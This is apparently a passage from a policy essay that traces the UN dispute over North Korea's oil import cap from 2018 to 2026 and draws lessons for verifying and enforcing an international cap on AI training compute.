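The sponsors also provided satellite images for 20 of the 56 deliveries, whereas the American submission of September 2018 had images for at most six of 148. China still complained that "only a small portion" had imagery. More images could resolve that complaint, but they couldn't meet China's demand for the exact amount in each shipment, because an image of a tanker doesn't show how many barrels it unloads.

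Both governments replied within three days and said they would act on the proposal later. By November the Committee had still not made a finding.

### 2021 to 2023: more sponsors

Governments kept submitting estimates every year until the Panel closed. Fifty of them said that North Korea had imported at least 525,000 barrels in 2021, according to NK Pro. Fifty-two submitted estimates the next year, including the whole G7 and every EU member except Sweden, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap*. Fifty-five did so for 2023. The table below shows how the submissions changed, and the volumes in its first three rows exclude declared fuel.

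| Year | Governments | Period covered | Deliveries counted | Estimated barrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, first request | 1 | 1 January to 30 May | 89 | 506,529 to 1.37 million |
| 2019 | 26 | 1 January to 23 April | 70 | About 405,000 to 1.09 million |
| 2020 | 43 | 1 January to 30 May | 56 | Nearly 600,000 to over 1.6 million |
| 2021 | 50 | Part or all of the year | – | At least 525,000 |
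| 2022 | 52 | January to August | – | Up to 792,383 |
| 2023 | 55 | 1 January to 15 September | 87 | Up to 1.5 million |

The 2021 estimate of 525,000 barrels may have been a maximum, although NK Pro described it as a minimum. NK News' *North Korea's illicit fuel imports jumped 70% in 2022, UN data suggests* gives a maximum of 792,383 barrels for 2022. The rise of 70 per cent works out if the 2021 figure covered about nine months and came from the same method. If tankers were only a third full, smuggling would have brought in about 194,000 barrels in those months, and even with the 91,909 declared barrels the total would have been well below the cap.

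The 2023 figures were stronger evidence of a breach. NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) reports 87 deliveries in eight and a half months. If the 1.5 million barrel estimate again assumed tankers loaded to 90 per cent of deadweight, loading them to only a third would still give about 556,000 barrels, more than the cap. The number of sponsors rose steadily whether the estimate was strong or weak, so it is a better measure of diplomatic support than of how good the evidence was.

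By then the Committee had agreed on conversion rates, which removed one of the two main objections of 2020, but the requests still failed. NK Pro reported that China and Russia remained unconvinced by the figures for 2021. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) reports that the two countries blocked action on the 2023 request.

Most of the illicit transfers that investigators documented in 2018 took place in the East China Sea. In March 2023, the UN Panel of Experts reported that large tankers were now supplying North Korean ships further north, inside North Korea's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The move probably made the transfers harder for foreign patrols to photograph.

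### Russia closes the Panel

Russia vetoed the Panel's renewal in March 2024, which it could do because the Council had always extended the mandate for about a year at a time. The cap has no end date, so it stayed in force without the Panel to investigate. In September 2018, Russia had demanded the Panel's conclusions before it would consider a halt to deliveries.

In October 2024, eleven governments set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), accuses Russia of closing the Panel to escape scrutiny. North Korea had been sending Russia ammunition and missiles for the war in Ukraine since the autumn of 2023, and the Panel had begun to investigate. An American diplomat, Jennifer Locetta, made the same accusation in VOA's *It's Time to Stop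 Illicit Funding of the DPRK Nuclear Program*. Both accusations come from Russia's opponents, but the timing supports them. The Panel's last report, which covered the arms shipments, appeared on 7 March 2024, and Russia's veto came the same month.

Unlike the Panel, the MSMT does not need Russian or Chinese experts to approve its wording. This lets it make blunter statements, but it also gives Russia and China an easy reason to ignore them. Its statement that the Panel had "repeatedly pointed out" a breach in every year since 2018 is wrong for at least the first year, because the Panel said it lacked definitive evidence of a breach in 2018.

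### Fuel from Russian ports

Before 2024, the main dispute was about fuel that unknown suppliers sold at sea. Russia itself was then accused of loading North Korean tankers in port without reporting it. *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels* (Holland, 2024) cites an unnamed American official who said in early May 2024 that Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels in March alone and had already pushed North Korea's imports above the annual cap. The fuel came from the Pacific port of Vostochny.

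The MSMT took its own fuel figure from a joint analysis by the BBC and the Open Source Centre, a London research group. They counted 43 visits by more than a dozen North Korean tankers to an oil terminal in the Russian Far East from March to October 2024, and estimated that the ships collected over a million barrels. That is about 125,000 barrels a month, somewhat less than the American figure for March.

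This evidence resolves several questions that the 2018 count left open. A tanker at a loading terminal has almost certainly come for fuel, and the terminal's location shows which country supplied it. The quantity is still an estimate. A million barrels over 43 visits is about 23,300 per visit, about 50% more than an average tanker from the 2018 table could carry. North Korea has bought larger ships since then, so the figure is plausible. Even if the tankers were no bigger than in 2018, 43 full loads would total about 660,000 barrels, still well over the cap.

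When the MSMT checked the Committee's website in April 2025, declared deliveries for 2024 were about 60 per cent of the cap, or roughly 300,000 barrels. A small part of the Russian fuel may be in both figures, because Russia was still reporting in early 2024. Even so, the total is far above the cap of 500,000 barrels. Lloyd's List reported that the deliveries continued in 2025, citing the sources of the intelligence in the MSMT's report.

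### The declared total passes 95 per cent

Declared deliveries for 2025 reached 483,139 barrels, or 96.6 per cent of the cap, according to South Korean opposition lawmaker Yoo Yong-won in Asia Today's *South Korean lawmaker says North Korea evaded U.N. sanctions* (2026). That total was 8,139 barrels above the level at which the Committee's Secretary must tell all states to stop deliveries. All three threshold notices were therefore due even under the Russian rule that only declared fuel counts. Under that rule, none had been due in 2021 or 2024, when declared deliveries stayed below 75 per cent of the cap.

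It is unclear whether the Secretary sent any of the three notices, but the stop order would have achieved little. If deliveries were spread evenly over the year, the total passed 475,000 barrels around 25 December, and the supplier's report for that month probably arrived after the new allowance had begun. The two earlier warnings would have been more useful because, on the same assumption, they were due around 10 October and 6 December. Agreement on conversion rates made the notices possible, but they still depend on reports that may arrive weeks or months late.

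According to Yoo, Russia has not reported any refined petroleum since early 2024. China must therefore have declared nearly all of the 2025 total, which is more than five times the 91,909 barrels listed on the Committee's website for 2021. The 2025 total was just under the cap, and China's crude oil reports in 2018 added up to exactly the full crude allowance. This could mean China plans its declared sales around the cap, in which case the cap still restrains some of the trade.

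Russia's failure to report also keeps the official total below the cap. Only 16,861 barrels of the 2025 allowance were left, about three days of Russian deliveries at the rate the American official gave for March 2024. Under the rule Russia defended in 2018, a supplier can keep the official total low by not reporting its deliveries, even though it has a duty to do so.

### Seven times the cap

South Korea's National Intelligence Service estimates that actual imports in 2025 were much higher. Yoo published the estimate on 7 June 2026. Yonhap's *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026) reports that refined oil from China and Russia came to more than seven times the cap, or over 3.5 million barrels, of which about 3 million were undeclared. That would be roughly four-fifths of the 4.4 million barrels a year that North Korea was importing before the first cap,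 according to 2017 American figures.

The published accounts do not include the agency's method for reaching this number. It is far above the million barrels that the Open Source Centre estimated for eight months of 2024, so either Russian deliveries grew very quickly or the agency also counted a lot of undeclared fuel from China, which Yonhap calls the main supply route. Yoo used the estimate to attack the government for imposing no new sanctions. But the agency had little political reason to exaggerate, because it serves President Lee Jae-myung, whom Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes as more open to engaging North Korea than his predecessor.

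Satellite images suggest that North Korea was preparing to import more fuel. In July 2025, workers at Nampo were laying pipelines and building a storage tank at a new oil pier, according to SI Analytics' *Expansion of Oil Import Infrastructure in Nampo* (2025). The company expects the pier to let more or larger tankers unload at once.

The South Korean figure of seven times the cap is similar to OFAC's maximum for 2018, 3.78 million barrels, which assumes every tanker was full. The South Korean figure is apparently a best estimate rather than a maximum, so comparing the two does not show whether imports have risen or fallen since 2018.

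The Committee has done little in response. It began 2026 without a chair because Council members were still negotiating who would lead the Council's subsidiary bodies, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Committee could still agree on ship listings in October 2018, but these have since slowed. A 2026 joint statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for action on seven vessels that governments had nominated in December 2025 and that the Committee was still considering.

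### Back to the 2018 dispute

Russia and China kept objecting to later requests even after the sponsors supplied more images and the Committee agreed on conversion rates, so it is unlikely that the missing rate or a shortage of photographs stopped the Committee in 2018. The hopes raised by the Singapore summit cannot explain the later refusals either, since North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022.

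Different evidence might still have persuaded Russia and China. Every request from 2018 to 2020 relied on analysts counting tankers and assuming how full they were, and the later ones probably did too. No government ever gave the Committee cargo records for 500,000 barrels in a single year, so Russia and China could raise the same objection each time without contradicting themselves. The extra sponsors did not supply the missing records, because they mostly endorsed an existing count rather than making their own. The Panel noted that the data from the 43 governments were consistent with the reports it had been receiving from one member state since 2018.

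The tanker counts look more credible in hindsight. They fell in early 2020, when North Korea closed its borders, and NK News found that estimated volumes for 2022 were still well below those of 2018 to 2020. If analysts had been mistaking routine harbour traffic for imports, the counts would probably have followed the border closure less closely. This supports the number of deliveries but not the load factor, which accounts for most of the uncertainty about 2018.

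Russia's conduct since 2024 is weak evidence of its motives in 2018. According to the MSMT, North Korea had sent Russia as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition and more than 11,000 troops by the end of 2024, so Russia had strong new reasons to supply fuel. The deliveries from Vostochny also do not show that Russia was secretly the source of the 2018 fuel. Most of the documented transfers that year took place in the East China Sea, and several of the suppliers had links to Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore.

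The 2024 deliveries may also be easier to verify than those of 2018. The Russian terminal presumably has loading records for 2024, which would settle how much fuel the terminal supplied if Russia released them. In 2018, North Korean tankers often filled up from several small boats without registration numbers, and there may never have been a complete record of what they took on.

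## What the dispute implies for a limit on AI computing power

The American total for 2018 depended mostly on how full North Korea's tankers were, which nobody outside the country could see. A compute cap, a proposed legal limit on the computation used to train or run an AI system, would raise a similar problem, because outsiders can count a developer's chips more easily than they can tell how much computation the chips did.

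Developers train an AI model by adjusting the numbers inside it, often hundreds of billions of them, until its output improves. The usual unit for this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Proposals state the totals in powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Computation is a stand-in for how dangerous a model is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

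### Caps and reporting thresholds

No international compute cap is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Miotti and Wasil wrote an early draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States have since published a full treaty text. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps these numbers.

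A cap of 10²⁴ operations is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and the strict caps among them range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

The European Union's AI Act sets a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with more than that counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission and take on extra safety duties, but may train a model of any size. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. This is an administrative nuisance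 for a reporting threshold, but if the threshold were a cap, each of those models would violate it.

Two proposals from November 2026 would limit something other than the size of a training run. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research into more capable AI. OpenAI called for evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. There is no agreed unit for how smart AI is relative to people, so a limit of that kind would be harder to apply than a cap in barrels or operations.

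The texts also differ on who decides that someone has passed the limit.

| Text | Limit | Consequence of passing it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations in one training run | Violation of the treaty | A council of the United States and China, by consensus |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² operations in one training run | Prior approval and monitoring | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
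| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training one model | Notification and safety duties | European Commission |
| Larsen and Dean | 15 per cent of a company's computing power | Breach of the company's limit | An independent auditor checks the company's figures |

### A worked example

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers how to estimate the computation they have used. One of the two methods looks very much like the American tanker formula:

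operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

For AI chips, the equivalent of the load factor is utilisation, the share of their peak speed that they actually achieve. Suppose a treaty sets a cap of 10²⁶ operations, and satellite images and sales records show that a data centre has 50,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The data centre trains one model for 60 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.59 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.

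| Utilisation | Operations | Share of the cap | Day on which the run passes the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 per cent | 0.86 × 10²⁶ | 86% | Not within 60 days |
| 50 per cent | 1.30 × 10²⁶ | 130% | Day 47 |
| 90 per cent | 2.33 × 10²⁶ | 233% | Day 26 |

The run breaks the cap if utilisation, which an outsider cannot see, is above 38.6 per cent. The 90 per cent in the bottom row is probably unrealistic, since Scher and colleagues call even 50 per cent optimistic, but the realistic range still falls on both sides of the cap. In an older guide, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggested 30 per cent for language models and 40 per cent for other models, though they were unsure which rate was best. These rates give 0.78 × 10²⁶ and 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations respectively.

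The second method works from the model's design, so it does not require an estimate of utilisation. For many language models, the total number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations at about 17 trillion tokens. The developer knows both numbers but will not publish them if it is hiding a run. They correspond to the sellers' records that gave the Panel an exact figure for the *Yuk Tung*.

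Even an honest developer's figure might not show whether a training run exceeded the cap. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent. With that margin, a run with a reported total between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁶ could be above or below the cap. In the example, utilisation rates from about 30 to 55 per cent give totals in this range. Larsen and Dean think the stricter auditing scheme in their proposal could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If auditors could measure a training run that accurately, only rates between 36 and 41 per cent would leave the result in doubt.

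The oil cap applied to total deliveries in a year, whereas most limits on AI computing power apply to a single training run. If the data centre trained two models, each with 0.65 × 10²⁶ operations, the total would be the same as in the middle row, but neither run would exceed the limit. An accuser would therefore also have to show that the chips were training one model, rather than training several or serving customers. The tanker analysts faced a simpler version of this problem when they had to decide whether a ship in port had come to unload.

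A lower cap of 10²⁴ operations would end the argument about utilisation for a data centre of this size, because its chips would pass that limit in about 17 hours at 33 per cent utilisation. But at 50 per cent utilisation, only about 390 such chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 60 days. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find facilities with around 10,000 chips or more, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find one with 1,000. Lowering the cap would therefore shift the problem for governments from arguing about how heavily visible chips had been used to finding much smaller facilities.

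### Fixing the count in advance

The arithmetic above is hypothetical. The provisions of the drafts and the EU guidance come from the texts named, but the lessons for a compute treaty are mostly inferences from the oil case.

The Committee's members spent years without a rate for converting tons into barrels. A limit on computing raises a similar problem with numerical precision. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the data centre in the example trained with 8-bit numbers at 33 per cent utilisation, it would perform 1.71 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the cap. If the rule counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, the total for the same run would be 0.86 × 10²⁶, below the cap. The choice of rule could therefore double the total, whereas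 the highest conversion rate for oil was only 31 per cent above the lowest.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief*. Scher and colleagues would use either the raw count or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Their rule gives the same count as the EU's for 8-bit training but is probably stricter for 32-bit training, where each operation would count double if the equivalence follows the number of bits. The double counting would stop developers from using higher precision to get more work out of each counted operation.

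Negotiators would also have to decide which computation counts as part of a training run. The Commission includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training material produced by another AI model), even for samples the developer discards. It excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, because this may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. It also excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. These exclusions are sensible for a reporting threshold but would become loopholes under a cap. A developer close to the limit could publish its synthetic data and stop counting the computation used to generate it.

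If all this is written into a treaty, the rules will go out of date quickly. The Commission expects its own list of exclusions to change as technology does. If any member can block a revision, a member that benefits from an outdated rule has good reason to do so, and the rule may stay in place for years. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem for the limits themselves by letting the director-general of the treaty's technical body change them at once if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A similar power over the counting method would also be useful, but it would allow the director-general to make a lawful run illegal halfway through.

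### Undeclared computing

The United States and Russia disagreed in 2018 about whether smuggled fuel counted toward the cap. A treaty limiting AI computing power could avoid most of this kind of dispute by making it a serious violation in itself not to declare a computing run, with the same consequences as exceeding the cap.

The MIRI draft comes close to this. A developer would have to report any run above 10²² operations before starting it, and the 50,000 chips in the example would pass that level in about ten minutes at 33 per cent utilisation. The draft would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. An inspector who found that the data centre was undeclared could prove a violation without knowing its utilisation. In the oil case, a photograph of a transfer at sea could also prove a violation, but only the import total could trigger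 a halt.

This approach makes accusations easier to prove, including those against people who have done nothing dangerous. A company might forget to register a small cluster, or an intelligence agency might refuse to register one that has nothing to do with AI. The MIRI draft goes further by requiring governments to assume that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The same presumption would apply to a careless developer and to a government secretly racing its rivals.

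A limit on a company's or country's total computing would still require an estimate of undeclared use. The treaty should say who makes this estimate and that it counts towards the limit. It could also set a default utilisation rate, say 50 per cent, that applies unless the operator produces records showing a lower one. In the oil dispute, Russia and China were able to object to the American load factor indefinitely without offering their own. A default rate would put the burden of proof on the operator, which holds the records. However, to clear itself, the operator would have to show commercially or militarily sensitive logs to a rival.

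### Proof and false accusations

Suppose the investigators in the example know only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, and consider every rate in that range equally likely. The chance that the run broke the cap is then 57 per cent. If the treaty's standard of proof were "more likely than not", the investigators would have to conclude that the run broke the cap, and they would be wrong in 43 per cent of such cases.

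They could instead require the lowest plausible estimate to exceed the cap. A developer could then run the same chips for 77 days before anyone could accuse it of a breach. If the true rate was 50 per cent, it would have used 1.67 × 10²⁶ operations by then. This strict standard of proof would in practice raise the cap by as much as two-thirds. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the legal limit lower, but lawful developers would then have to give up some harmless training.

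The certainty required for a finding should depend on its consequences. If fuel deliveries had been halted by mistake in July 2018, Russia and China would have lost less than half a year of small sales. A mistaken finding about AI could do far more harm. Under the MIRI draft, a government could respond to "credible evidence" of a violation with cyberattacks, seizures of chips or even military strikes, without waiting for the council to agree. The draft sets a similarly worded standard, "credible information", for an inspection. Force would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, but the council would review it only after the damage was done.

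In resolution 2397, the Security Council set different standards of evidence for different measures, and a compute treaty could do so more systematically. Reasonable suspicion could justify an inspection, while a halt to training might require a probable breach, and the use of force might require near certainty. Inspections expose trade and military secrets, and governments could demand them just to harass a rival. Scher and colleagues would limit them to 20 a year in each country. A government that made several false accusations would also find it harder to persuade others of a true one.

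### What happens while members disagree

A hold in the 1718 Committee allowed fuel deliveries to continue. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the effect of a disagreement depends on the decision being made. A declared training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before it starts, so a disagreement blocks the run. Operators must also switch off any chips whose activity the technical body cannot verify. But a surprise inspection or a finding that someone has broken the treaty needs a consensus of the council, so a disagreement prevents either from going ahead.

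On paper, this lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory, since the council's decision rule doesn't require an accused member to abstain. The accuser would then have only its own intelligence and the right to act on it. That is worse than the position of Security Council members in 2018, who had no treaty allowing them to use force over disputed tanker counts.

Training runs also move faster than sanctions diplomacy. In the example, the run passes the cap on day 47 at 50 per cent utilisation, while a hold in the Committee could last six months. The MIRI draft would give an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. Those deadlines are short enough, but the council has no deadline for reaching consensus.

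One solution would be an automatic pause of, say, thirty days when a technical body finds reasonable grounds for suspicion. Inspectors would be present during the pause, which would then end unless the body found stronger evidence. The direct cost would be moderate. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the 50,000 chips would have cost about $1.6 billion, so a month of idleness would waste roughly $32 million of their value if they last four years. The lost time could matter much more to a company in a close race, so governments would be tempted to raise suspicions about each other's developers. A treaty would need some penalty for doing so in bad faith.

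### Where the comparison fails

The Panel never inspected a North Korean port, whereas a treaty could give inspectors access to data centres. Inspectors could watch the chips, measure their power use and repeat parts of a declared training run to check the developer's account. Chips might eventually record their own use securely. If these methods worked, inspectors could measure utilisation at declared sites, which would avoid a dispute like the one over load factors in 2018. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained do not yet exist at the quality a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip methods to take another two to five years, and would rely on inspectors until then.

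Chips are also easier to track than fuel. Anyone with a small tanker can sell diesel at sea, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for producing them. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory, but existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Although the research covered only large sites, they conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Developers can also split a training run between sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the growing success of such decentralised training makes violations harder to detect.

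A fixed cap on computing power would also become less effective over time. A barrel of diesel moves a truck about as far in 2026 as it did in 2018, but better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this among the reasons it is hard to exclude small data centres from monitoring. A government could comply with the cap and still build the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into training methods for this reason, but compliance with that restriction would be much harder to check than a chip count.

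A late finding would also do less good under a compute limit than under the oil cap. The Committee could not recover fuel that North Korea had burned, but it could have stopped later deliveries, which the country needed every month. A developer that has finished a training run can copy the model and use it for years. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not prevent people from using models already released openly. A compute treaty therefore depends much more on stopping a run before it ends. This is an argument for acting on weaker evidence than the oil cap required, at least where the action is only a pause.

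The largest difference is probably who stands accused. North Korea had no seat on the Committee, and its defenders were protecting a small trade and a precedent. Under a compute cap, the accused may be the United States or China, either of which would have a veto and a great deal to gain from a more capable model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A credible public finding would therefore matter more than it did in 2018, when the United States could already use its own sanctions against the smugglers.

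A powerful state could also leave a compute treaty. The Security Council imposed the oil cap on North Korea without its consent, while a compute treaty would bind only governments that joined. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest data centre construction so far has taken. In the example, four months is long enough to complete the 60-day run twice, so the inspectors would have to stay until the notice expired.
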